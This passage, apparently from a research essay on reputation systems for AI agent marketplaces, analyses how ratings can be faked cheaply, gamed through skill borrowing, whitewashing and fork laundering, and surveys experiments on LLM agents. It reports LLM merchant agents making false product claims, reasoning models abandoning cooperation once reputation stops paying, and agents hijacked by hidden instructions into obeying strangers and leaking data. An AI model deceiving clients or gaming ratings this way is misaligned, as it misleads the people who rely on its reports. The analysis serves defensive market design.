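Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since a company that sets up wallets for genuine customers would leave the same trace. The test would also miss an attacker who funds every wallet separately. But some groups of wallets are almost certainly fraudulent. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

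On Ethereum, the fake praise seems to have gone mainly to agents that clients might hire. Of 253 rated agents with a valid registration file and at least one declared service, 205 had flagged ratings. Of those 205, 61 had only flagged ratings. The other 144 also had unflagged ratings, and removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points, mostly on a 100-point scale. This median applies only to those 144 agents, not to all Ethereum agents or even all 253 in this group. The 11.0 in the table also includes 20 agents with incomplete or missing registration details.

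Scores on BNB Smart Chain rose when Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, more likely because those ratings were mass-produced than because they were slander. Twenty wallets funded from the same source wrote about three quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70.

Faking is cheap. A rating costs a reviewer a median of 5.5 cents in fees on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. One is often enough, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and it accepts almost any number. To move the average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to a target $\tau$, an attacker submits

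$$(n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero.

Xiong and colleagues recommend enforcing a fixed range for ratings, among other changes. With a range of 0 to 100, pulling the same agent below 50 would take about 1,550 ratings of zero, but on Base that would still cost only around four dollars. They also recommend checking that a reviewer has paid the agent. A reviewer can attach a proof of payment, but nobody verifies it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without one. Even a verified payment would prove little if the money went from an operator to its own agent, so they would also limit the combined influence of wallets with a common source of funds.

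### Using payments as ratings

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer trust from payments instead of ratings. They collected records of 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The payments were worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

Their system, Anduin, starts from the providers a buyer has already paid. It finds other clients of those providers and looks at whom else they have paid. Suppose a buyer has paid a data service $4. One other client has paid the same service $8 and an unfamiliar auditor $8, and a second client has paid each of them $1. Anduin has three ways of scoring the auditor for this buyer:

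- The max-flow rating is 4, because the trust that flows to the auditor can't exceed what the buyer has spent.
- The summed rating treats each client separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, which makes 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of clients who link it to the auditor, here two, and lets them share the total. The first client can then carry more than 4, and the rating is 8.

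The two relaxed versions exist because pure max-flow often gives candidates the same score, since many reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending. In the test, 78% of buyers had ties.

An operator can create fake clients and have them pay its own auditor. This costs little more than the transaction fees, since the operator gets the money back. But the fake clients also have to pay a provider the buyer already uses, and that money goes to someone else. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, a fake provider's score can't exceed the amount its operator has paid to such outside providers.

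Ramji and colleagues tested the rules using 90 days of payments and the 813 buyers who, in the following 30 days, paid an established provider for the first time. They first measured how often each rule ranked that provider at the top of a list averaging 381 candidates. They then added a fake provider with unlimited fake clients and calculated the cheapest way for it to reach the top of every buyer's list.

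| Rule | Actual next provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying clients | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of clients shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Max-flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rule predicts purchases about as well as counting shared clients and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The cost of manipulating it, $8,259, is a little over 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days, so an attacker could recover it by capturing that share of their spending for another 90 days. Large buyers are easier targets because the attack costs less relative to their spending. The biggest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that.

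The true cost may be lower, because the calculation counts payments to outsiders as a complete loss. An operator that needs web data anyway can buy it through its fake clients. The proof also applies only if no honest client has ever paid the fake provider, so it doesn't cover a service that wins real customers and then lowers its quality.

Payments also don't show whether the work was good. A client who paid for an empty security report counts in the auditor's favour as much as a satisfied one. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs made only one payment. Nobody can record a complaint, which prevents slander through ratings but also means that a careless auditor loses only the future payments of clients who notice. The test measured whether buyers would choose a provider but didn't check whether that choice was right.

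Honest newcomers lose their entry score under this rule. An auditor with no history doesn't appear on a buyer's list until someone who shares a provider with that buyer has paid the auditor. Satisfied customers elsewhere in the market don't help. The auditor may have to rely on a curated directory for its first clients, or else pay for visibility as an attacker would, by using fake clients that buy from popular providers. New buyers have a similar problem, because the system can't rate anyone for them until they have paid somebody.

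### Separate scores for separate skills

A single score can also mislead when every rating is true. An agent with hundreds of good marks for weather data may know nothing about security audits. The natural remedy is a separate score for each skill, but most agents will have few ratings for any one skill. A rule can fill the gap by counting evidence from related skills at a reduced weight $\beta$ (beta). If an agent has done $n_1$ jobs in the skill a client needs, with average result $o_1$, and $n_2$ jobs in a related skill, with average result $o_2$, its score is

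$$s = \frac{n_1 o_1 + \beta\, n_2 o_2}{n_1 + \beta\, n_2}.$$

*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) finds that using evidence about an agent's other skills to judge a given skill helps most when agents differ widely, evidence is scarce and the skills are correlated. In a simulation with one observation per skill, this method cut the loss from choosing the wrong agent by 40% compared with using each skill's evidence alone.

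They also examined published results for 14 agents, built on older models such as GPT-4o, in a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. Using the best agent for each app, instead of the best overall agent for every app, would have raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. Part of this gain is probably luck, because the agents were chosen and scored on the same tasks.

Borrowing lets an operator use a reputation earned on an easy skill to get a high score on a hard one. Suppose an agent has completed one note-taking task perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. With $n_1 = 0$, the formula reduces to $\beta n_2 o_2/(\beta n_2) = o_2$. The agent gets a perfect score for phone tasks, regardless of the weight $\beta$ or the number of note-taking tasks it has completed. In Xia and Wang's test with $\beta = 0.1$, such an agent beat every honest competitor. The gap in competence between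 the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

Limiting the number of easy jobs that count doesn't help, because one easy job is enough. The defence that worked was to ignore related skills until an agent has done at least one job in the skill the client needs. An attacker can get round this by deliberately failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks. An attacker with two or more failures didn't succeed within the 64 tasks that Xia and Wang allowed, but the formula implies that 128 tasks would make up for two failures.

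Another defence is to take the amount of evidence into account. If each note-taking task counted as a tenth of a good mark in the simple formula with an entry score of 1/2, one task would give the agent a phone score of only 0.52, and it would need 80 to reach 0.9. Both defences also hold back an honest agent that is good at one skill and wants to move into a related one.

### Paying for honest feedback

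Even genuine clients may not report what happened, either because they don't bother or because they fear losing a supplier. A market can pay them for feedback, with the amount depending on how well each report agrees with other clients' reports. This can make honesty worthwhile if every client of a service gets the same quality on average, because a client's own experience is then the best guide to what others will report. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, point out that the method isn't guaranteed to work if the provider chooses how much care to take with each client. If an auditor cheats one client and serves the next ten well, for example, the cheated client's honest report will disagree with all the others.

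Their alternative relies on repeat clients. After each job, the provider can admit failure and refund the price, and nobody leaves a rating. If the provider claims success, the client may complain. A complaint gives the provider a bad mark, but the client also pays a small fine, because the two accounts conflict and there is no way to tell which is false.

In one equilibrium, the provider always takes care and refunds the jobs that go wrong anyway. It stays honest because it would otherwise lose the client's future business. In Jurca and Faltings's example, a delivered pizza sells for 1 and is worth 2 to the client if it arrives warm, while a restaurant charges 1.2. Prompt delivery costs the provider 0.8 and succeeds 99% of the time. This equilibrium can last if the same client orders at least about once every six weeks.

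In other, worse equilibria, the provider sometimes cheats and the client keeps quiet because complaining costs money and the restaurant is expensive. Jurca and Faltings prove that, in the equilibria where neither side could do better without hurting the other, at most 10% of the reports in this example are false, all of them undeserved good ratings. If the restaurant charged 1.1, the limit would fall to 5%, since clients would put up with less cheating. A client can also complain persistently until the provider expects a complaint every time. If providers believe that 40% of clients always report honestly, they will cheat a persistent client at most once.

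This mechanism offers some protection against slander. A client that complains about a good delivery reveals itself as malicious, and the provider can then refund that client's orders without doing the work, which prevents the client from rating it again. But a client with unlimited identities can slander the provider once under each. A provider can also use false identities to escape a bad mark. If the mark affects only the next ten sales, the provider can cheat a real customer and then make ten sales to itself. Jurca and Faltings suggest transaction or entrance fees to stop this, although honest traders would have to pay them too.

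### Buying a score back and losing one unfairly

Fake ratings limit how much a bad mark can cost an agent. Suppose an agent can restore its score next period for a price $F$. It survives to pay that price with probability $\delta$, so a bad mark costs it at most $\delta F$. If clients detect a share $q$ of careless jobs, care is worthwhile only if

$$c \le q\,\delta F.$$

The auditor with two good marks and ten bad ones needs 23 more good marks before clients will hire it again. On Base, 23 fake ratings cost about six cents. Suppose an audit brings in $20 and careful work costs $8, the same proportions as before. The auditor can now escape its bad record, but it won't spend $8 on careful work to avoid paying six cents for fake ratings. Agents with good scores have no reason to be careful either, because they could repair any damage just as cheaply.

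If fake ratings were expensive enough, buying them could work partly like paying an entry fee. With $\delta = 0.9$ and clients who detect one careless job in four, $F$ would have to be at least $36 to make careful work worthwhile. A capable agent would pay up to $120 to return, because that is the value of its expected future profits. If $F$ were between $36 and $120, the agent could buy its way out of a reputation trap and would then have a reason to do good work. Rules such as Anduin's, which force an attacker to spend real money, can raise $F$ towards this range.

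False bad ratings can exhaust an agent's trust through no fault of the agent. An auditor with nine good ratings and one bad one has a score of 0.83. Six false bad ratings, which cost less than two cents on Base, reduce it to 0.56. The auditor then needs nine more good ratings to get back to 0.7, and earning that many through free audits costs more than it brings in. Its operator would do better to abandon the name or buy nine fake good ratings. Even an honest operator may therefore start faking ratings, which would make the scores less informative to clients.

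The risk of slander also weakens incentives before any slander occurs, because a good record is worth less to an agent that may soon lose it however well it works. Suppose clients never forgive a bad mark, and in each period there is a 20% chance that somebody slanders an auditing agent. The agent will take care only if clients detect at least about one careless job in four, compared with one in thirteen without slander.

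Discarding suspicious ratings helps with both problems, but a market shouldn't assume that an agent with fake praise has paid for it. On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents without even a registration file had received flagged ratings, and many of their operators probably never asked for those ratings. If the market punished agents for receiving fake praise, an operator could ruin a competitor by buying it praise that was obviously fake.

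## Whether a language-model agent can have a reputation

So far, we have assumed that a name refers to one agent whose conduct responds to the ratings it receives. An eBay seller more or less fits that description. But a language-model agent consists of a model, a prompt containing its standing instructions, a memory stored in a database, and tools such as a browser or a payment account. Its operator can replace any of these overnight. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation mechanisms are therefore the wrong way to govern such agents.

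### What a reputation needs from its bearer

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for a working reputation mechanism, which they draw from evolutionary biology, game theory and economics:

1. The rated party persists, so old ratings still apply to it.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. The same parties interact repeatedly.
4. Both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
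5. Others can observe its behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
6. It experiences the loss of its reputation as costly.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others see what happens to those with bad reputations and adjust their own behaviour.

People roughly meet these conditions because each has a single body that they can't copy or leave behind. Social exclusion also hurts them, and Hu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which it activated a region that also responds to physical pain.

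They then describe four features of language-model agents that undermine these conditions. One is that an agent has no fixed boundary. If the operator replaces Claude with GPT or removes a tool, the agent keeps its name and score but may behave differently.

An agent has no settled character, since a new prompt can give the same model a different persona. In one study, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Asking the agent whether it has changed doesn't help much. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can describe its identity consistently while the identity that guides its conduct drifts.

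A language-model agent's model doesn't learn while in use, so any lesson from a bad mark has to be stored as text that the operator can edit or delete. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which the prompt tells an agent that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may write that it is sorry and will do better, but the lesson is lost when the context resets.

Finally, copying or replacing an agent takes little effort. This makes whitewashing easy and allows what the paper calls fork laundering, in which somebody copies a trusted agent's behaviour by sending it many queries, modifies the copy and runs it under another name.

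The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled which state should be held responsible for a crime or a contract. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because they don't even share a body. They conclude that a high score is harmful because it encourages clients to delegate important work to something the score no longer describes. They want to replace scores with constraints that apply before and during the work, such as cryptographic proof of an agent's configuration, continuous monitoring and automatic shutdown.

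### Prediction and deterrence

This argument makes two claims. One is that an agent's past conduct doesn't predict its future conduct, in which case a score wouldn't inform clients. The other is that fear of a low score doesn't change the agent's conduct, in which case a score wouldn't deter careless work. An operator can rewrite a prompt in a minute, which makes old scores less informative but also lets the operator respond to a bad score by improving the agent's work.

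The sixth condition is stronger than deterrence requires. The test for whether care pays, $c \le q(V_H - V_L)$, does not require suffering. Someone or something only has to compare the cost of care with the income at risk and act on the result, which an operator can do with a spreadsheet.

Hu and colleagues also consider four traditional purposes of punishment and find that none applies to an agent, because it can't suffer what it deserves, be deterred by the threat of punishment, reform itself, or be put out of action while identical copies remain available. But a market only has to direct clients away from bad work and make good work pay, and it can do both without giving anyone what they deserve or changing the model.

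How much the two claims matter depends on what has happened to the agent.

Suppose an auditing agent has 95 good marks and 5 bad ones, giving it a score of 0.94. Its operator switches to a cheaper model but keeps the same name, and every audit now goes wrong. The score stays above 0.7 until the 36th bad mark after the switch. If clients knew about the switch and counted each older mark as a tenth of a mark, the score would start at 0.875 and fall below 0.7 at the fourth. Clients can correct for an update fairly well if they hear about it. The operator still has a reason to avoid bad marks after the update, as long as it wants to keep using the name.

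Hu and colleagues suggest resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes. This would stop a weak new model from benefiting from an old model's reputation, but it would also make whitewashing easy. The operator of the auditor with a score of 0.21 could change one word of the prompt and return to an entry score of 1/2. An honest operator with a score of 0.94 might put off a security fix to avoid losing its record. A rule that let changes lower scores but never raise them would prevent this whitewashing, but it would give no credit to an operator who had replaced a bad model with a good one.

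If an operator runs a thousand identical copies of its auditor under one name, each rating is evidence about all of them, so their behavior is easier to predict than that of a firm with a thousand employees. A replica run by an outsider starts without a record, so it has no score that could be inaccurate. Fork laundering can still deceive clients who trust the replica because it behaves like an agent they know, but it doesn't transfer the original's score.

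Suppose the operator adds "finish every audit within a minute" to the agent's prompt. This is an ordinary decision to cut corners, the kind reputation is supposed to deter. The normal type in Levine's model can make the same decision in any period.

The wide range of personas a model can adopt is also weak evidence of how much one agent varies while its prompt stays the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares language models to actors or authors who can simulate many characters, and offers the comparison as a way to predict how AI assistants behave. To judge whether a score is informative, clients would need to know how much an agent's work varies from job to job under a single prompt.

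Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the messages and web pages it reads. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports on a two-week test in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information.

Hijacking is probably the most serious problem for predicting an agent's behavior from its reputation. Hundreds of good marks from honest clients are weak evidence of what an agent will do under attack, and a high score makes it a more attractive target. A low score doesn't deter the attacker, who loses nothing by it, but it can give the operator a reason to pay for better security.

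### Agent, model or operator

Hu and colleagues accept that a market can hold identifiable operators responsible for today's agents. They expect assigning responsibility to become harder as agents delegate work to other agents, because the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for decisions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually, some agents may have no responsible person, such as agents that other agents have created, abandoned agents that are still running, and agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing.

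A long chain weakens deterrence but needn't destroy it. If an auditing agent hires a scanning agent that misses a flaw, the auditor's operator loses business and has a reason to choose a better scanner. Deterrence also doesn't require the operator to be publicly known. As Gatta and colleagues point out, exclusion, loss of access and the cost of re-entry can make an identity persist economically even when nobody can connect it to a real person. An agent without an operator is harder to deter. A bad score would reduce the income that pays for its computing, but this would deter the agent only if its own software responded to the threat.

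For the other agents, the market can attach a score to the agent's name, the model it runs on or its operator.

| Bearer of the score | What the score helps to predict | Who loses by a bad mark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Work by one configuration while it stays the same | Its operator, until it drops the name | Names and configurations are easy to replace |
| Model | Abilities and faults that agents on this model share | The model's developer and everyone who builds on it | Prompts, tools and spending on checks differ |
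| Operator | Lasting habits, such as skimping on checks | The operator's whole business | Clients must be able to identify the operator, whose services may differ in quality |

A score for the model covers many agents. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most relied on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a score can be informative, but it gives individual operators little reason to take care.

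Suppose fourteen operators each run an auditing agent on the same model, and clients see only the model's score. As before, care costs 0.4 and an agent's future income is worth 5.4. Suppose also that clients detect every careless job, and that one careless agent reduces each agent's future income by a fourteenth. A careless operator loses only 0.39, which is less than the 0.4 it saves. All fourteen operators have the same incentive, so all are careless. If a single operator ran all fourteen agents, it would bear the whole loss of 5.4 and take care.

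A reputation meant to deter bad behavior is best attached to the operator. To predict how well a job will be done, clients would also want a record of how the particular agent has performed on that type of work.

### When members share a name

A group can also discipline its own members. *Sustaining Group Reputation* reports a laboratory experiment in which people in groups played a trust game. In this game, one player can entrust money to another, who may or may not return a fair share of the gains. Partners changed each round, and players knew only which group their partner belonged to. The researchers varied whether information about group members' transactions was available and whether members could punish one another.

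*Sustaining Group Reputation* reports that, because information was shared, a group's good behaviour led to larger gains from later exchanges and bad behaviour to smaller ones. The threat of punishment from within the group was enough on its own to discourage bad behaviour. The developer of a shared model could similarly threaten to cut off careless operators. Each of the fourteen operators in the example would then risk its own access to the model as well as a small part of the common reputation.

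Language-model agents can also judge strangers by their group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold and had them divide points for ten rounds. Each agent then made separate decisions about whether to keep points or give them to a member of either group. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

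Most models favoured their own group more after a history in which its members had favoured one another. With GPT-4.1 mini, this history widened the gap between the two groups by 3.8 points out of 10, and by 3.5 points even for new members whose group was all the agent knew about them. But when a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and a member of the other had been generous, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous individual, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. After one member's scandal, agents gave less to that member but didn't punish the rest of the group.

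These results suggest that a shared name matters most when agents can't see individual records, but the size of the effect isn't very stable. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history for GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-6 Astra split its points equally in 590 of 592 replies after the ordinary ten rounds.

### Binding an agent to an accountable party

To hold an operator responsible, clients need to be able to trace an agent to its operator. The Agent Name Service lets them do this through internet domain names. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed it as a directory in which agents could find and verify one another. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it intended to launch the service as an open standard (Rudra, 2026, *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*).

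Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how registration works:

1. The operator applies for a name under a domain, such as payments.example.com, and a registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain.
2. The agent gets two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate from a public authority. The other comes from a private authority and covers a name that includes the agent's version, such as v1.0.0.payments.example.com.
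3. The authority records every change in the registration's status in a public log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't remove any.

Another agent can then check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that whoever is replying holds the right cryptographic key. An ordinary web certificate proves less. GoDaddy's *why the agent economy needs a digital passport* notes that compromised code can run under a valid certificate, and that these certificates don't identify an agent's version and can't be revoked fast enough.

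But none of the three checks examines the model or prompt that produces the agent's answers. If the operator replaces the model without declaring a new version, the checks still pass. They also don't prevent an operator from registering another domain, which typically costs around ten dollars a year. That is more than a blockchain registry entry costs, but much less than the profit from one large theft. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the specifications as drafts and lets applications decide what a verified agent may do.

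Other proposals try to identify the software as well. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, describe BAID, a method that links a responsible user, an agent's code and an identity on a blockchain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour, a cryptographic identity and a statement of delegated liability. The aim is to tie a running agent to a particular model, so that an operator can't secretly swap the model.

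| Method | What a successful check shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 identity | Someone with the right wallet controls the entry | Who that is, and what software is running |
| Agent Name Service | The agent holds the key for a current registration under a verified domain | Whether the declared version is running, and what other domains the operator has |
| BAID | A particular user, program and blockchain identity belong together | Whether the program does good work, and whether the user can pay for the harm it does |

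Many ERC-8004 entries have no working agent behind them, so Xiong and colleagues recommend that discovery tools hide these placeholders and give them no reputation.

Proofs about software also face what Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem. A fingerprint that includes the agent's memory changes with every job, so a record tied to it can never grow. If the fingerprint leaves memory out, somebody can change how the agent behaves through its memory without changing the fingerprint. And if an agent gets its answers from another company's model, proof of the agent's own code doesn't establish which model that company is running.

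### Agents that see other agents' records

Experiments provide some evidence about whether language-model agents use reputations and whether they try to protect their own. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* tested RepuNet with twenty GPT-4o mini agents, some with selfish and some with cooperative starting preferences. The table gives average rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

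| | Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | Joining an energy-saving programme | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

RepuNet makes a large difference, but the reason is unclear because it asks agents to write down what they think of others, describe how others probably see them, and decide whom to deal with again. Agents may have cooperated to protect their reputations, because they had stopped meeting defectors, or because the prompts kept mentioning reputation. Hu and colleagues add that every agent kept its identity and configuration throughout, which nobody can guarantee in an open market.

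Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested more directly whether agents respond to the value of future payoffs. Their agents played a donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor, but it could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In theory, selfish agents can sustain cooperation this way if the game has no known end and their discount factor is at least $c/b$.

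The control group had the same instructions for choosing actions but couldn't gossip. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five runs per model, the agents cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
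| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

When the game had a known last round, the first four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip. They also cooperated less when the discount factor was lower. The theory predicts both results for players who protect a reputation only while it benefits them. These results count against the claim that an agent must feel pain for the prospect of a bad reputation to affect it. They also suggest that these models might stop making an effort once they had exhausted others' trust in them.

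Gossip worked partly because the messages were clear without further explanation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when they knew what the numbers meant, several models did worse than with full messages. This could be a problem for ERC-8004, where a rating is a number with two labels of the reviewer's choosing.

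Records also work less well when different models have to deal with one another. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models in every combination across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six defected when they played once with no mechanism to support cooperation. Repeated play with the same partner helped, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed and agents had to rely on records of each other's past play. Binding contracts and a trusted mediator worked best. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions, so they don't have to interpret a stranger's history.

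Client agents also have to act on what they learn. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated a market in which experts know better than their customers what service the customers need, as mechanics and doctors do. Among experts instructed to value total welfare, reputation reduced inadequate service and overcharging but increased unnecessary service. Repeated dealings did little to keep experts honest, because the customers, who were also language-model agents, didn't punish dishonesty.

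When agents write the ratings, they may pay too little attention to context. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of actions in a three-player game. With only basic information about the game, both approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of the other players' reputations. If raters behave this way, an agent that punishes a known cheat by refusing to help it will usually damage its own reputation.

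### Agents that see their own score

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents respond to others' scores and to the prospect of being rated themselves. Five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones. Telling them that future opponents would see their choice, rather than that it was anonymous, raised cooperation by only 12 points. For the other two models, the opponent's score made a difference of 37 points, and being told that future opponents would see their choice made a difference of 4.

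These models were much better at using other agents' reputations than at maintaining their own. However, each game ended after one round and future opponents were only mentioned in the prompt, so a model lost nothing by ignoring them.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had thirty merchant agents write product listings and compete for sales over six rounds. The agents could see their own star ratings. False claims made a listing more attractive but led to complaints, which lowered the merchant's rating and future sales. The study used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

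There were four versions of the market:

- Merchants could lie without any effect on their ratings.
- Lying was still free, but merchants sometimes got a general prompt to reflect, which didn't mention ratings or honesty.
- Lying lowered ratings, and merchants got the same general prompt.
- Lying lowered ratings, and after each fall the merchant got a note telling it to watch its rating and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them.

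The general prompt had almost no effect on lying, even when it included the falling ratings and sales. The specific note reduced lying, although it never mentioned honesty. When the note stayed in the merchants' memory, the share of false claims among those they added fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 for the other two, compared with free lying and the general prompt. Explaining in every round that lying lowers ratings and that ratings affect sales was much less effective, and about half of the added claims were still false.

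Memory also mattered, because merchants without a stored note started lying again once their ratings recovered. This supports Hu and colleagues' point that an agent doesn't keep a lesson by itself. But a short piece of text was enough to preserve the lesson, and an operator who is losing sales has a reason to supply that text. A score's deterrent effect may therefore depend on the operator even when the agent can see the score.

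In this market, ratings drifted back up on their own when complaints stopped, so merchants didn't face a score that was too hard to recover from. RepuNet's agents form an opinion of their own reputation, but that opinion follows from their conduct, so it is hard to tell whether a low opinion changes what they do next. No published experiment seems to assign agents a very low score and measure how they then behave.

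Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by giving copies of one auditing agent the same job and the same rule that clients hire nobody below 0.7. Some copies would have eight good marks and three bad ones, for a score of 0.69, and need only one more good mark to reach 0.7. The others would have the record of the auditor with a score of 0.21 and need 23. If incentives determine how hard the agent works, the copies at 0.69 should be careful and those at 0.21 careless.

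If all the copies are careless, they may be acting like the bad auditor their records suggest. If all of them are careful, the model's training may be keeping them honest where reputation can't. Training could possibly have this effect, since GPT-4o sellers in a market experiment by Lei and colleagues cheated only about 13% of the time even though cheating was always profitable.

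## How many bad marks to tolerate

Careful agents get bad marks too. A data source may go offline in the middle of a job, or a client may misread a report and complain. If such problems lead to a bad mark on 1% of jobs, the chance that an honest agent has at least one after 100 jobs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After 500 jobs it is over 99%. A market that excludes agents after a single bad mark will exclude almost every honest agent that stays long enough.

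If the market excludes agents only after a third mark, it excludes 8% of honest agents within 100 jobs, but 88% within 500. Any fixed limit eventually excludes most honest agents. New agents keep arriving, though, so many agents can still be in good standing at any one time. An agent that can receive several more marks before being excluded also has less reason to avoid the next one.

### A limit that applies to both sides

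*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) works out which limits on bad marks are stable when agents deal with each other in random pairs and both have records. For example, two data agents might each clean half of a dataset that both will then sell. The table gives the first agent's payoff.

| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
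| Careful | $1$ | $-l$ |
| Careless | $1+g$ | $0$ |

An agent gains $g$ by being careless with a careful partner. If it is careful and its partner is not, it loses $l$.

An agent's record is its number of bad marks. It gets a mark each time it is careless, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it also gets one by mistake after a careful job. Good work never removes a mark. Agents follow a strategy called GrimK, in which they are careful if both partners have fewer than $K$ marks and careless otherwise.

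Let $\mu$ (mu) be the share of agents with fewer than $K$ marks. If agents live long and errors are rare, GrimK is a strict equilibrium only if

$$g < \mu < \frac{l}{1+l}.$$

Both limits depend on how much an agent loses by getting a mark. An agent in good standing gets a mark whenever it meets a bad partner, because it is then careless too. It expects to meet $\mu/(1-\mu)$ good partners before that happens and earn 1 from each. An agent one mark away from the limit on marks loses all of these earnings if it gets another. If this loss were greater than $l$, the agent would do careful work even for a bad partner to protect its record, and bad agents would go unpunished. This gives the upper limit on $\mu$.

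An agent with a clean record suffers the same loss only if it lives long enough to use up its other marks, which has probability $1-\mu$. Its expected loss is therefore $\mu$, which must exceed the $g$ it would gain by cheating.

A suitable $\mu$ exists only if $g < l/(1+l)$. With $g = 0.5$ and $l = 2.5$, the condition holds, and at most about 71% of agents can be in good standing. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, where agents swap security audits, carelessness saves an agent the same amount whatever its partner does, so $g = l$ and the condition fails. Clark and colleagues show that when $g \ge l$, no strict equilibrium based only on agents' own past actions can sustain cooperation.

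### Too strict and too lenient

The table shows how the choice of $K$ would affect outcomes if everyone followed the rule, given agents that last five periods on average, an error rate of 2%, and the same payoffs.

| Limit $K$ | Agents in good standing | Expected cost of a first mark | Gain from cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.02 | 0.5 |

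Only a limit of two bad marks keeps agents with clean records careful. With a limit of one, agents cheat because so few good partners remain that a clean record is worth little. With a limit of three, hardly any agents reach the limit within a lifetime, and a first mark does almost no harm.

The outcome can depend on the agents' starting records. If every agent starts with a clean record and follows the rule with $K = 2$, the share in good standing settles at 99%. If they all start in bad standing, it settles at 65%. With these payoffs, only the 65% outcome is an equilibrium. At 99%, an agent loses less from a first mark than it gains by cheating, because it seldom meets the bad partners who would cause it to get a second mark.

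This rule creates a permanent group of agents with exhausted trust. Once an agent has $K$ marks, every partner will be careless with it whatever it does. Its continuation value is zero, and careful work would only reduce its payoff by $l$. In the example with $K = 2$, about 35% of agents have exhausted their trust at any time, and only 42% of meetings lead to cooperation. Letting good conduct remove marks wouldn't raise the maximum share of cooperators that this kind of strategy can sustain in the long run.

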